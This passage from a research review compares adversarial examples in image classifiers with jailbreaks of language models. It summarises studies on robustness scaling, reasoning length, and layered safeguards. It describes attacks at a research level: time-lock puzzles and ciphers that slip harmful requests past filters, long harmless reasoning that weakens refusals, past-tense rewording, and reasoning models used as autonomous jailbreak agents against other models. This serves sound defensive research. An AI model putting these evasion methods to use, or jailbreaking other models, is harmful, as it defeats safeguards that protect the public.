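In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* raised a more basic challenge to the case for superposition. Much of that case rested on single neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who wrote the paper and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the best-known examples and now thinks researchers misread them. Many came from InceptionV1, the image classifier that labelled the panda a gibbon. After ordinary improvements to the classifier's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99% to 100% of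 the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

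Other work supports this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as the features that researchers extract with a separately trained network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" to the output for both. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

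Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more detailed data from Goodfire. In one Qwen model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. They grant that some neurons are mixed. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This complicates the claim that large models are simple to read, but it does not test whether each neuron has one job.

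These findings weaken the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, but they weaken the explanation of adversarial examples less. Even if every neuron represented a single concept, neurons would still have to communicate through a smaller set of numbers that the layers share. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) makes this point about any perfect set of features, which a model would still have to write and read through a low-dimensional channel. The neuron studies also mostly describe ordinary inputs, while an attacker looks for unusual ones. A more direct test would be to attack the original InceptionV1 and Cammarata's cleaner version at the same ε. If both failed equally often, mixed neurons could hardly be the main cause.

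Interference could explain attacks that use altered pictures or gibberish strings, because these can produce combinations of internal activity that ordinary inputs never do. The gibberish suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Interference isn't needed to explain attacks that use fluent role-play, because they combine ideas in ways that are common in fiction.

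### Limits from geometry

Some researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues (2019), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, consider pictures as points on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. They pick a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. V measures how tightly the pictures of that class cluster, and equals 1 if they are spread evenly. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or within distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

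1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, fewer than one picture in seven million is classified correctly and has no adversarial example within distance ε, although opposite points on the sphere are more than 3 apart. This is because in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any boundary that divides it in half.

The guarantee disappears if V is above about seven million. Real photographs of cats probably cluster tightly enough to put V far above that, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise. Raising the dimension does not by itself make the classes relatively easier to attack. Enlarging a picture, for example, adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours. The theorem also assumes that the classifier must label every point, so it may not apply to a classifier that can answer "don't know".

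The proof also does not show that an attacker could find the nearby point. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* criticizes geometric arguments in general for explaining why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient step finds them. For language models, the theorem is most relevant to image inputs. Text has no comparable sphere, and a small distance between two prompts does not guarantee that they mean the same thing.

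Chen and colleagues illustrate that last problem with safety detectors, which judge whether a request is harmful. A suffix of twenty tokens is long enough to ask the model to refuse and explain the danger, which makes a harmful request harmless. A detector should then change its verdict, so nobody can prove that it will resist every suffix of that length.

Randomised smoothing, adapted to text, has produced proven guarantees against small changes. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of about two changed tokens anywhere in the request. For one built on Llama 3 8B, it covered about six, but only within an added suffix. Text classifiers can therefore be made robust to small changes, but most jailbreaks change far more than that, so this robustness rules out few of the attacks that people use.

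### Limits from computing power

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) proves a limit on filters that guard a language model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that takes a set amount of computation to solve and that extra processors cannot speed up. An attacker puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks innocent. The language model has enough time to solve it, but a filter with less computing power does not. The filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let both through or block both.

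The proof relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption and shows only that some language models have this weakness. The model must be able to recognise the puzzle, solve it and act on the contents. Ball and colleagues also describe a setting in which filtering outputs is intractable, and conclude that no filter outside the model can guarantee safety.

Their result does not rule out several defences. A filter with as much computing power as the model could also solve the puzzle, though it might double the computation needed for every answer. A probe that reads the model's internal activity, like the one in Anthropic's two-stage system, can use what the model has already computed. The model could also decode the request and then refuse it.

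The complex ciphers that got past Anthropic's biology classifier are the closest practical match, but they are far simpler than time-lock puzzles, and a better filter could learn to decode them. The theorem depends on a gap in computing power between two systems, so it doesn't cover an image classifier that works alone. It also has little bearing on role-play and persuasion, which even a weak filter can read.

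### Persuasion and role-play

Chen and colleagues analyse only strings optimised by an algorithm, not prompts written by people or by other language models, because optimised strings are easier to analyse formally. The two kinds of attack also seem to have different causes. An altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, and a person would not notice the change. But a user's claim to be a security tester does change the request and would sometimes justify a different answer, and it could also fool a human assistant.

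In very general terms, jailbreaks and adversarial examples both work because a model learned a rule from examples that did not cover what an attacker would try. The same explanation applies to spam filters and Go programs, and it does not help developers choose which change to make to a model. Explanations based on safety training are more specific about why role-play jailbreaks work.

A network with less interference might therefore resist gibberish strings and altered pictures but still fail when a prompt falsely claims permission. None of these shared explanations accounts well for fluent rewrites, which were the most successful attacks in Franco's tests. Those tests did not include token search.

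## Whether larger models and longer reasoning help

Developers have made models more capable by training larger networks on more data and by letting them reason longer before they answer. Researchers have tested whether these steps also make models harder to attack.

### A predicted ceiling for classifiers

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked one out for adversarial training. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 pictures and fitted the results to

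L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. Even with perfect pictures and unlimited computation, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

The law also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point. A larger run produced the 73.71% that leads RobustBench. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times what that run needed, but this estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond any network the team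 trained.

To measure human accuracy, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed their original class. Changes within 8/255 had apparently altered the right answer for these pictures.

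Without the 727 pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and human accuracy to 96.46%. The network is therefore more robust than the standard test suggests, but it still trails people by about 17 points. The human sample is small, with three raters from one team, and the comparison somewhat favors people because the attack was designed to fool the network.

### Language models used as classifiers

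Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, studied the same question in language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They turned the models into classifiers, so that each answer could be scored as right or wrong, by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that predicts a label. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

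The models performed six tasks. They sorted spam from ordinary email, judged whether film reviews were positive, and compared answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In two artificial tasks, they decided whether two strings matched and which of two words was longer. Each attack added a short string to the input. One chose the string's tokens at random, GCG used gradients to choose them, and BEAST built the string one token at a time without gradients.

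Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen models were mixed. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest reasoning model in each family best resisted harmful text planted in its own reasoning.

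Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on fresh attacks, as Madry and colleagues had done with images. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They were also more robust when the attacker moved the added string from the end of the input to slightly earlier. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably help any model.

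When researchers tested Qwen2.5 chat models on harmful requests, larger models were consistently harder to attack. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already been through safety training, and the researchers suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it.

The 2025 version of the study also measures how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the amount the attacker needed. If the attacker's computation grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, a defender who used 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. Larger models took more computation to attack overall, and if that trend continues, the defender could eventually gain the advantage. So far, this projection is based on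 classifiers attacked with short strings, and it doesn't cover role-play or persuasion.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested how this affects the adversarial robustness of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training.

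Longer reasoning helped most clearly on tasks with one right answer. In some, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker told it to give a different number. At any given attack strength, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted on a web page. Longer reasoning also helped against 35 known jailbreaks and improved accuracy on attacked and clean pictures.

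Longer reasoning did little against an attacking model that kept rewording harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading, because the attacker often removed the harmful intent and got information that OpenAI's policies may allow. Their explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether reasoning helps against the kind of attack that works best on chatbots.

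They also had forty testers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers wrote 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried these prompts at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
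| Success of prompts written at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The longest reasoning doubled the testers' work compared with the shortest, but the three levels in between hardly differed.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in twelve open models. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of prompt injections that QwQ-32B correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them throughout. A prompt injection breaks an explicit rule that the model can check, but whether a request is harmful is often a matter of judgement.

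The result reversed when Wu and colleagues counted the models' reasoning as well as their answers. One model's score against injections fell from about 90% to below 20%, because a longer text has more places for something forbidden to appear. This may not matter for injections, since a model can mention a planted instruction without obeying it. It matters more if users can read the reasoning and it reveals a password or the details of a harmful answer.

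Reasoning can also give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. Zaremba and colleagues found that a prompt could make a model think less, which made it easier to fool, and that attacks also succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) exploited the second weakness by leading models through long, harmless reasoning before they dealt with the harmful request. The attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests to four commercial models, including Claude 4 Sonnet. In an open model, the internal refusal signal weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer. Changing GPT-5 mini's official effort setting made little difference, with the attack succeeding on 72% of requests at minimal effort and 68% at high effort, a difference of two requests out of 50.

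Work from 2026 is divided on whether longer reasoning helps. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so that a model had to piece them together to see the harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning, for a much smaller gain than going from low to medium.

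Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, also tested harmless prompts and found that reasoning did not help any of the four open models tell them apart from harmful ones. With reasoning switched on, three of the models became more compliant overall. The fourth, gpt-oss, refused more of both kinds of prompt, so some of its gain in the long-text test may come from a greater readiness to refuse. The researchers could predict with up to 88% accuracy whether a model would refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning.

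This resembles the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models, except that the model now makes its early decision before the reasoning rather than before the answer. Reasoning seems most useful when a model has to work out that a request is harmful or that an instruction comes from an untrusted source. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so longer reasoning looks like a poor substitute for safety training. Reasoning may not help safeguards much either. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every language model tested detected attacks better without reasoning, though the test allowed only short reasoning.

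### Stronger models as attackers

Better models are also better at writing attacks. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusals from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets, in more than 600 pairings. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. An attacker's success rose almost in a straight line with its own score, and fell quickly once the target's score was higher. Their typical curve is

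logit(success rate) = 1.73 · (logit(a) − logit(t)) − 0.79,

where a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). When the two are equal, the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests, given up to 25 attempts at each. An attacker that scores 80% succeeds on about 68% of requests to a target that scores 62%. With the scores the other way round, it succeeds on only 9%.

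If this account is right, a more capable target is safer only until someone attacks it with an equally capable model. The curve also supports the suspicion that Fable 5.1 did worse against persuasion than Fable 5 partly because Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1.

Four early Llama models were exceptions to the curve. They were much more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, and the researchers left them out when fitting the trend for targets. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests done with leading developers, reports that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and credits investment in defences instead. Both findings can be true if companies protect equally capable models to very different degrees. Attackers don't always fit the curve either. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation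 of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes models with only a billion weights that could jailbreak much larger ones after being trained to do so.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, instructed four reasoning models to jailbreak nine other models in conversations of up to ten turns. They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced the most harmful kind of answer for 68 of 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target. The four attackers together jailbroke Claude 4 Sonnet on only 2.86% of requests. The attack by Zhao and colleagues had a 94% success rate against the same model, so its resistance to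 persuasion was a poor guide to its resistance to a different method.

Models can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Defenders can use the same abilities. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, to find weaknesses in its own systems. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that robustness improved when the company scaled up the attacker's search, the computation used for training and the range of practice settings together. OpenAI used the model to harden GPT-5.6, mainly against prompt injection. GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks and long conversations.

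### Two measures of improvement

Let S(B) be the share of harmful requests that an attacker with budget B can get a system to fulfill, where B is counted in attempts, hours or money. A system could improve by lowering S(B) at some fixed budget, or by raising the smallest B at which S(B) is above zero.

The time needed to find a jailbreak and the share of requests it works on can rank systems differently. Suppose testers need 4 hours to find a jailbreak of an old system, and it works on 50 of 100 requests. They need 40 hours to find one for a new system, but it works on 90 of 100. Further searching does not find a better jailbreak for either system.

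| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first success | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| Success rate with a budget of 10 hours | 50% | 0% |
| Success rate with a budget of 50 hours | 50% | 90% |

The first success now takes ten times as long, which protects the new system against anyone who gives up within a day, but it is worse than the old one against an attacker with 50 hours. The o1-preview results show a milder version of this pattern. Between the third and fifth levels of reasoning, the number of attempts needed rose from 15.6 to 22.6, while the success of prompts written at other levels barely changed.

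The best long-run evidence on how long a first successful jailbreak takes comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of leading systems since November 2023. Over several generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly, though they still found a way past every system's safeguards. This progress can't be credited to model size or reasoning alone, because companies were strengthening their safeguards over the same period. Zhu and colleagues found that when a jailbreak succeeds, a stronger model loses less of its ability.

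## Whether language models are easier to break than earlier classifiers

Testers now need hours to get past language models' safeguards, up from minutes in the past. Even so, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich argue that research on attacking and defending these models may not be making progress. They first posted their argument in February 2025. An early version was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, but by the time of the ICML conference in 2026 the title had become *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

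### The argument against progress

The argument has four premises:

- A decade of work failed to solve even a simple problem, making classifiers robust to changes of a fixed small size.
- Problems with language models are less clearly defined, because people disagree about what is harmful and attackers may use any prompt.
- They are harder to solve, because nobody can search efficiently for the worst prompt or train against it.
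- They are harder to evaluate, because fallible judges mark the answers and companies change their systems without notice.

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress. This conclusion is weaker than their paper's title, and they accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack.

The premise that the simple problem remains unsolved is mostly right. More than ten years after the first adversarial examples, the best CIFAR-10 network still mislabels about a quarter of attacked pictures. But ordinary networks mislabel all of them, so there has been a good deal of progress. Rando and colleagues think that researchers who cannot make progress on narrow, formal problems have little hope with broader ones. That follows only if the narrow problem is an easier version of the broader one, and some of the objections below claim that language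 models are easier to defend in some respects.

### Real attackers and toy problems

One objection is that definitions have become vaguer because researchers now study real attackers instead of small pixel changes. They could define a similarly artificial problem for language models, such as letting the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix, but they have mostly chosen to study real attacks.

Rando and colleagues hardly dispute this, but they reply that a paper should state whether it aims to expose a real security hole or to advance scientific understanding. In their view, a loose definition of harm is acceptable for the first aim as long as the danger is clear, while the second requires a precise problem on which others can measure progress. The objection therefore still explains why the definitions changed, but vague definitions still make results hard to compare.

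Precise problems are also possible for language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) independently reached similar conclusions and suggested some. In one, a developer trains a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden phrase. A working prompt exists by construction, so if an attack fails, the reason is that the attack is weak, not that the model is robust. Anyone can check whether the model revealed the key, so no judge is needed.

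Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, went further and gave jailbreaks a counterpart to ε. They counted how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. For any eight tokens in a row, w₁ to w₈, they then computed

perplexity = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) · 1/P(w₃ | w₂) · … · 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7).

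This measure is high when the text contains pairs of tokens that rarely occur together, as gibberish does. The researchers set a limit of 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. They also recorded the computation each attack used, and redesigned five known attacks to stay within the limit.

The most successful attack, a random search for tokens inside a fixed template, worked on 89% of requests without the fluency limit and 82% with it, averaged over ten open models. PAIR, which writes fluent prompts anyway, worked on 13% with or without it. The limit makes attacks comparable, but it doesn't keep the right answer the same, as ε is supposed to, because a fluent prompt may ask for anything.

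Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tasks can miss real dangers. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, and automated attacks had not revealed this. Tasks like the hidden key are therefore better for testing search algorithms than for estimating what a person could do by typing into a chat window.

### Forbidden outputs and layered safeguards

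Another objection is that defenders of a language model only have to stop certain outputs, while a classifier has to be right about everything. Rando and colleagues reply that attackers can split a forbidden question into innocent ones. They add that methods for spotting harm in a model's internal activity resemble old detectors for adversarial images, which later attacks evaded.

Schwinn and colleagues give a better reason to think that defenders have gained something. A second model can check the meaning of a chatbot's answer, whereas a classifier's label looks the same whether or not anyone tampered with the picture. Safeguard classifiers depend on this advantage. It is smallest where the same answer is harmless for one user and dangerous for another, as in much hacking, and it doesn't prevent attackers from asking for an encoded answer. The objection is therefore a reason to think that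 defenders can make attacks harder, but not that they can rule them out.

A related view is that layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't rigorously test complex, secret systems. They note that other areas of computer security have suffered serious breaches after companies kept researchers out.

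That reply is about what outsiders can know, but a system can be safer even if they can't measure its safety. Some outside testing is also possible, since companies let the UK's AI Security Institute attack their systems, though nobody else can repeat those tests exactly. Whether layers of defense are enough depends on the harm. A small failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but not for a weapon that a single attacker could use to kill many people.

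### Whether newer models are harder to attack

The last objection Rando and colleagues consider is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They answer that evaluations are too poor to establish this, and that any improvement is in the average case. They think models have barely improved in the worst case.

Their complaint about evaluation has merit. In the early version of their paper, they point out that a defence could use the judge itself as a filter, block whatever the judge calls harmful, and get a perfect score even if it let through everything the judge misses. Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers have lost a useful check. If an image defence survives an attack with no limit on how much the image can change, the test is faulty. Automated attacks on chatbots often fail even without a limit, so a failed attack doesn't show that the test is faulty.

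Schwinn and colleagues also expected outside researchers to break fewer published defences for language models than they had for image classifiers, because attacking language models takes much more computing power. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language model defences. Their team included staff of leading AI companies, however, so the prediction may still hold for groups with less computing power.

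The distinction between average and worst case is a less convincing reply. The time that expert testers need to find a universal jailbreak measures how hard it is to find one of the worst prompts, not how a typical prompt performs. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which may be the same comparison.

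The improvement is uneven. Davies reports that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The times also depend on the testers' methods, and a better method could quickly shorten them. Yet they are good evidence that some developers have made the worst attacks harder to carry out. This narrower objection is enough to refute the paper's title, though Rando and colleagues are still right that nobody has made such attacks impossible.

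### Four meanings of "easier to break"

Much of this disagreement comes from using "easier to break" for four different questions: whether a successful input exists, how much effort it takes to find one, how much skill that requires, and how much the attacker gains. The table gives answers for two image classifiers and two language models. The answers for the classifiers assume that the attacker has the weights and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

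| System | Does a successful input exist? | Cost of finding one | Skill needed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier | Yes, for practically every picture | A short gradient search | Enough to run public code | A wrong label |
| Adversarially trained classifier | Yes, for at least a fifth of the pictures it normally gets right | A short search for those, unknown for the rest | Enough to run public code | A wrong label |
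| Language model with safety training only | Yes, for most requests to many open models | From one reworded prompt to a long automated search | Often only ordinary language | Help, up to the limit of the model's ability |
| Language model with safeguard classifiers | Yes, at least for some requests | Often hours or days of expert work | Specialist, unless someone shares a method | Similar help, sometimes only with parts of a task |

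If the test is whether any successful attack exists, adversarially trained classifiers do best, but only because the test limits how much an attacker can change the input. Some classifiers also come with proofs of robustness, while Chen and colleagues note that researchers have done little comparable work on large generative models. For a chatbot that picks its words partly at random, this test is almost meaningless because nearly any answer has some tiny chance of appearing. In practice, too, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

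Ranking the four systems by the effort needed to break them reliably gives a different order. An undefended classifier takes the least effort and a well-guarded chatbot the most. Part of that gap arises because testers have the weights of image classifiers but usually not those of commercial safeguards. The effort is also measured in different units, and there is no way to convert a few seconds of computing into an afternoon of an expert's time.

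A language model without safeguards looks weakest, compared with earlier classifiers, in how little skill an attacker needs. Attacking an image classifier requires some code, while the criminals whose logs Cisco Talos recovered mostly just claimed to have permission. Attackers need more skill against the best safeguard classifiers, which public jailbreaks tend not to defeat. But the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique in February 2026, and anyone who obtained a working version would need much less skill than its inventors.

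The least disputed difference is in what an attacker gains by breaking the system. A wrong label is useful to an attacker only if another system acts on it, as when a malware detector lets a file through. A jailbroken model gives help that the attacker can use directly. That help improves as models do, so a system can become more dangerous when broken even as it becomes harder to break. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

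### What a fair comparison would need

An experiment could in principle compare whether successful attacks exist for a language model and an earlier classifier, and how much effort they take to find. Both systems would need to do the same task, with a right answer for each input, and the attacker would need the same bound ε on changes, the same budget and the same access to each. The experiment would then measure the share of inputs each system normally gets right that the attacker can make it get wrong. The attacker would also have to adapt the method to each system, because using the same altered inputs on both would favour the system they weren't designed for.

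Howe and colleagues come closest to answering this question for text. They counted only examples that a model had got right before the attack, checked that the added strings had not changed the right answers, and measured the attacker's computation. They also ran the same kinds of attack on spam detection and on refusal of harmful requests, using models from one family. But they chose a different attack strength for each task so that success rates would not all end up near 0% or 100%, which means the rates for spam and refusal are not comparable. Their classifiers were also converted language models rather than classifiers of the older kind.

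Other studies tested older and newer systems side by side. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) tested ChatGPT and two earlier models, DeBERTa-L and BART-L, on six sets of adversarial text. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the set, and on every set they succeeded less often than attacks on either earlier model. The test favoured ChatGPT in two ways. Most of the texts came from the AdvGLUE benchmark, which was built to fool models like BERT, as *DecodingTrust* (2023) explains, so those texts could fool ChatGPT only if they happened to transfer to it. The study also used DeBERTa-L and BART-L without training them for most of the tasks.

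In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) tested three vision-language models and the image networks inside them on the same altered pictures, at ε = 8/255. The language model added little protection when the task was to match a picture to its caption. One image network's score fell from 64.1% to 1.1%, and the score of InstructBLIP, a chatbot built on a network of that type, fell from 37.8% to 1.9%.

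On a set of school science questions, by contrast, the image networks lost almost all their accuracy, while the chatbots lost only about 8% of theirs. The questions came with written context, and many were about something other than the part of the picture under attack. The researchers attacked only the image network, not the whole chatbot, so a stronger attack might have closed much of the gap.

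The remaining comparisons are weaker:

- *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP, a newer network that links pictures with text, more vulnerable than standard classifiers on CIFAR-10. CLIP doesn't write answers, though, and its results may not hold for models that do.
- *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) found language models much more robust than older spam filters to edited text messages, but took the older filters' results from another study.
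- Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, reported that attacks never succeeded on two of three models. One of those results rests on seven attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%.
- *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) trained both kinds of text classifier on the same data but tested them with random noise, which is a poor guide to deliberate attacks.

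Even choosing a shared task is difficult. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) left Llama 3 8B and another generative model out of its robustness tests because they classified unaltered text worse than BERT did. A fair test would need either a task that both systems do well or a language model trained for the task.

The word "generative" also causes confusion here. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) cautiously concludes that they are, but its classifiers estimate how likely a picture is under each label, p(x | y), and then choose the label by Bayes' rule. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) applies the same idea to an image generator, and neither paper tested a chatbot.

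Images offer the best chance of a fair test, because ε means the same thing for a classifier and a chatbot. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) comes close by building adversarially trained classifiers into a chatbot. At 4/255, this roughly doubled the chatbot's average robustness when captioning pictures, raised it by half when answering questions about them, and improved its resistance to image jailbreaks by over 10%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests similar designs against a combination of attacks. These experiments compare chatbots with one another, not with the classifiers inside them. A direct comparison would have a chatbot and its classifier name the same objects, then attack each from end to end with the same budget. That would show whether adding a language model makes a classifier easier to fool, but not whether refusals are easier to overcome.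 Researchers could test refusals separately with a task like the hidden key, where the model is supposed to withhold the key.
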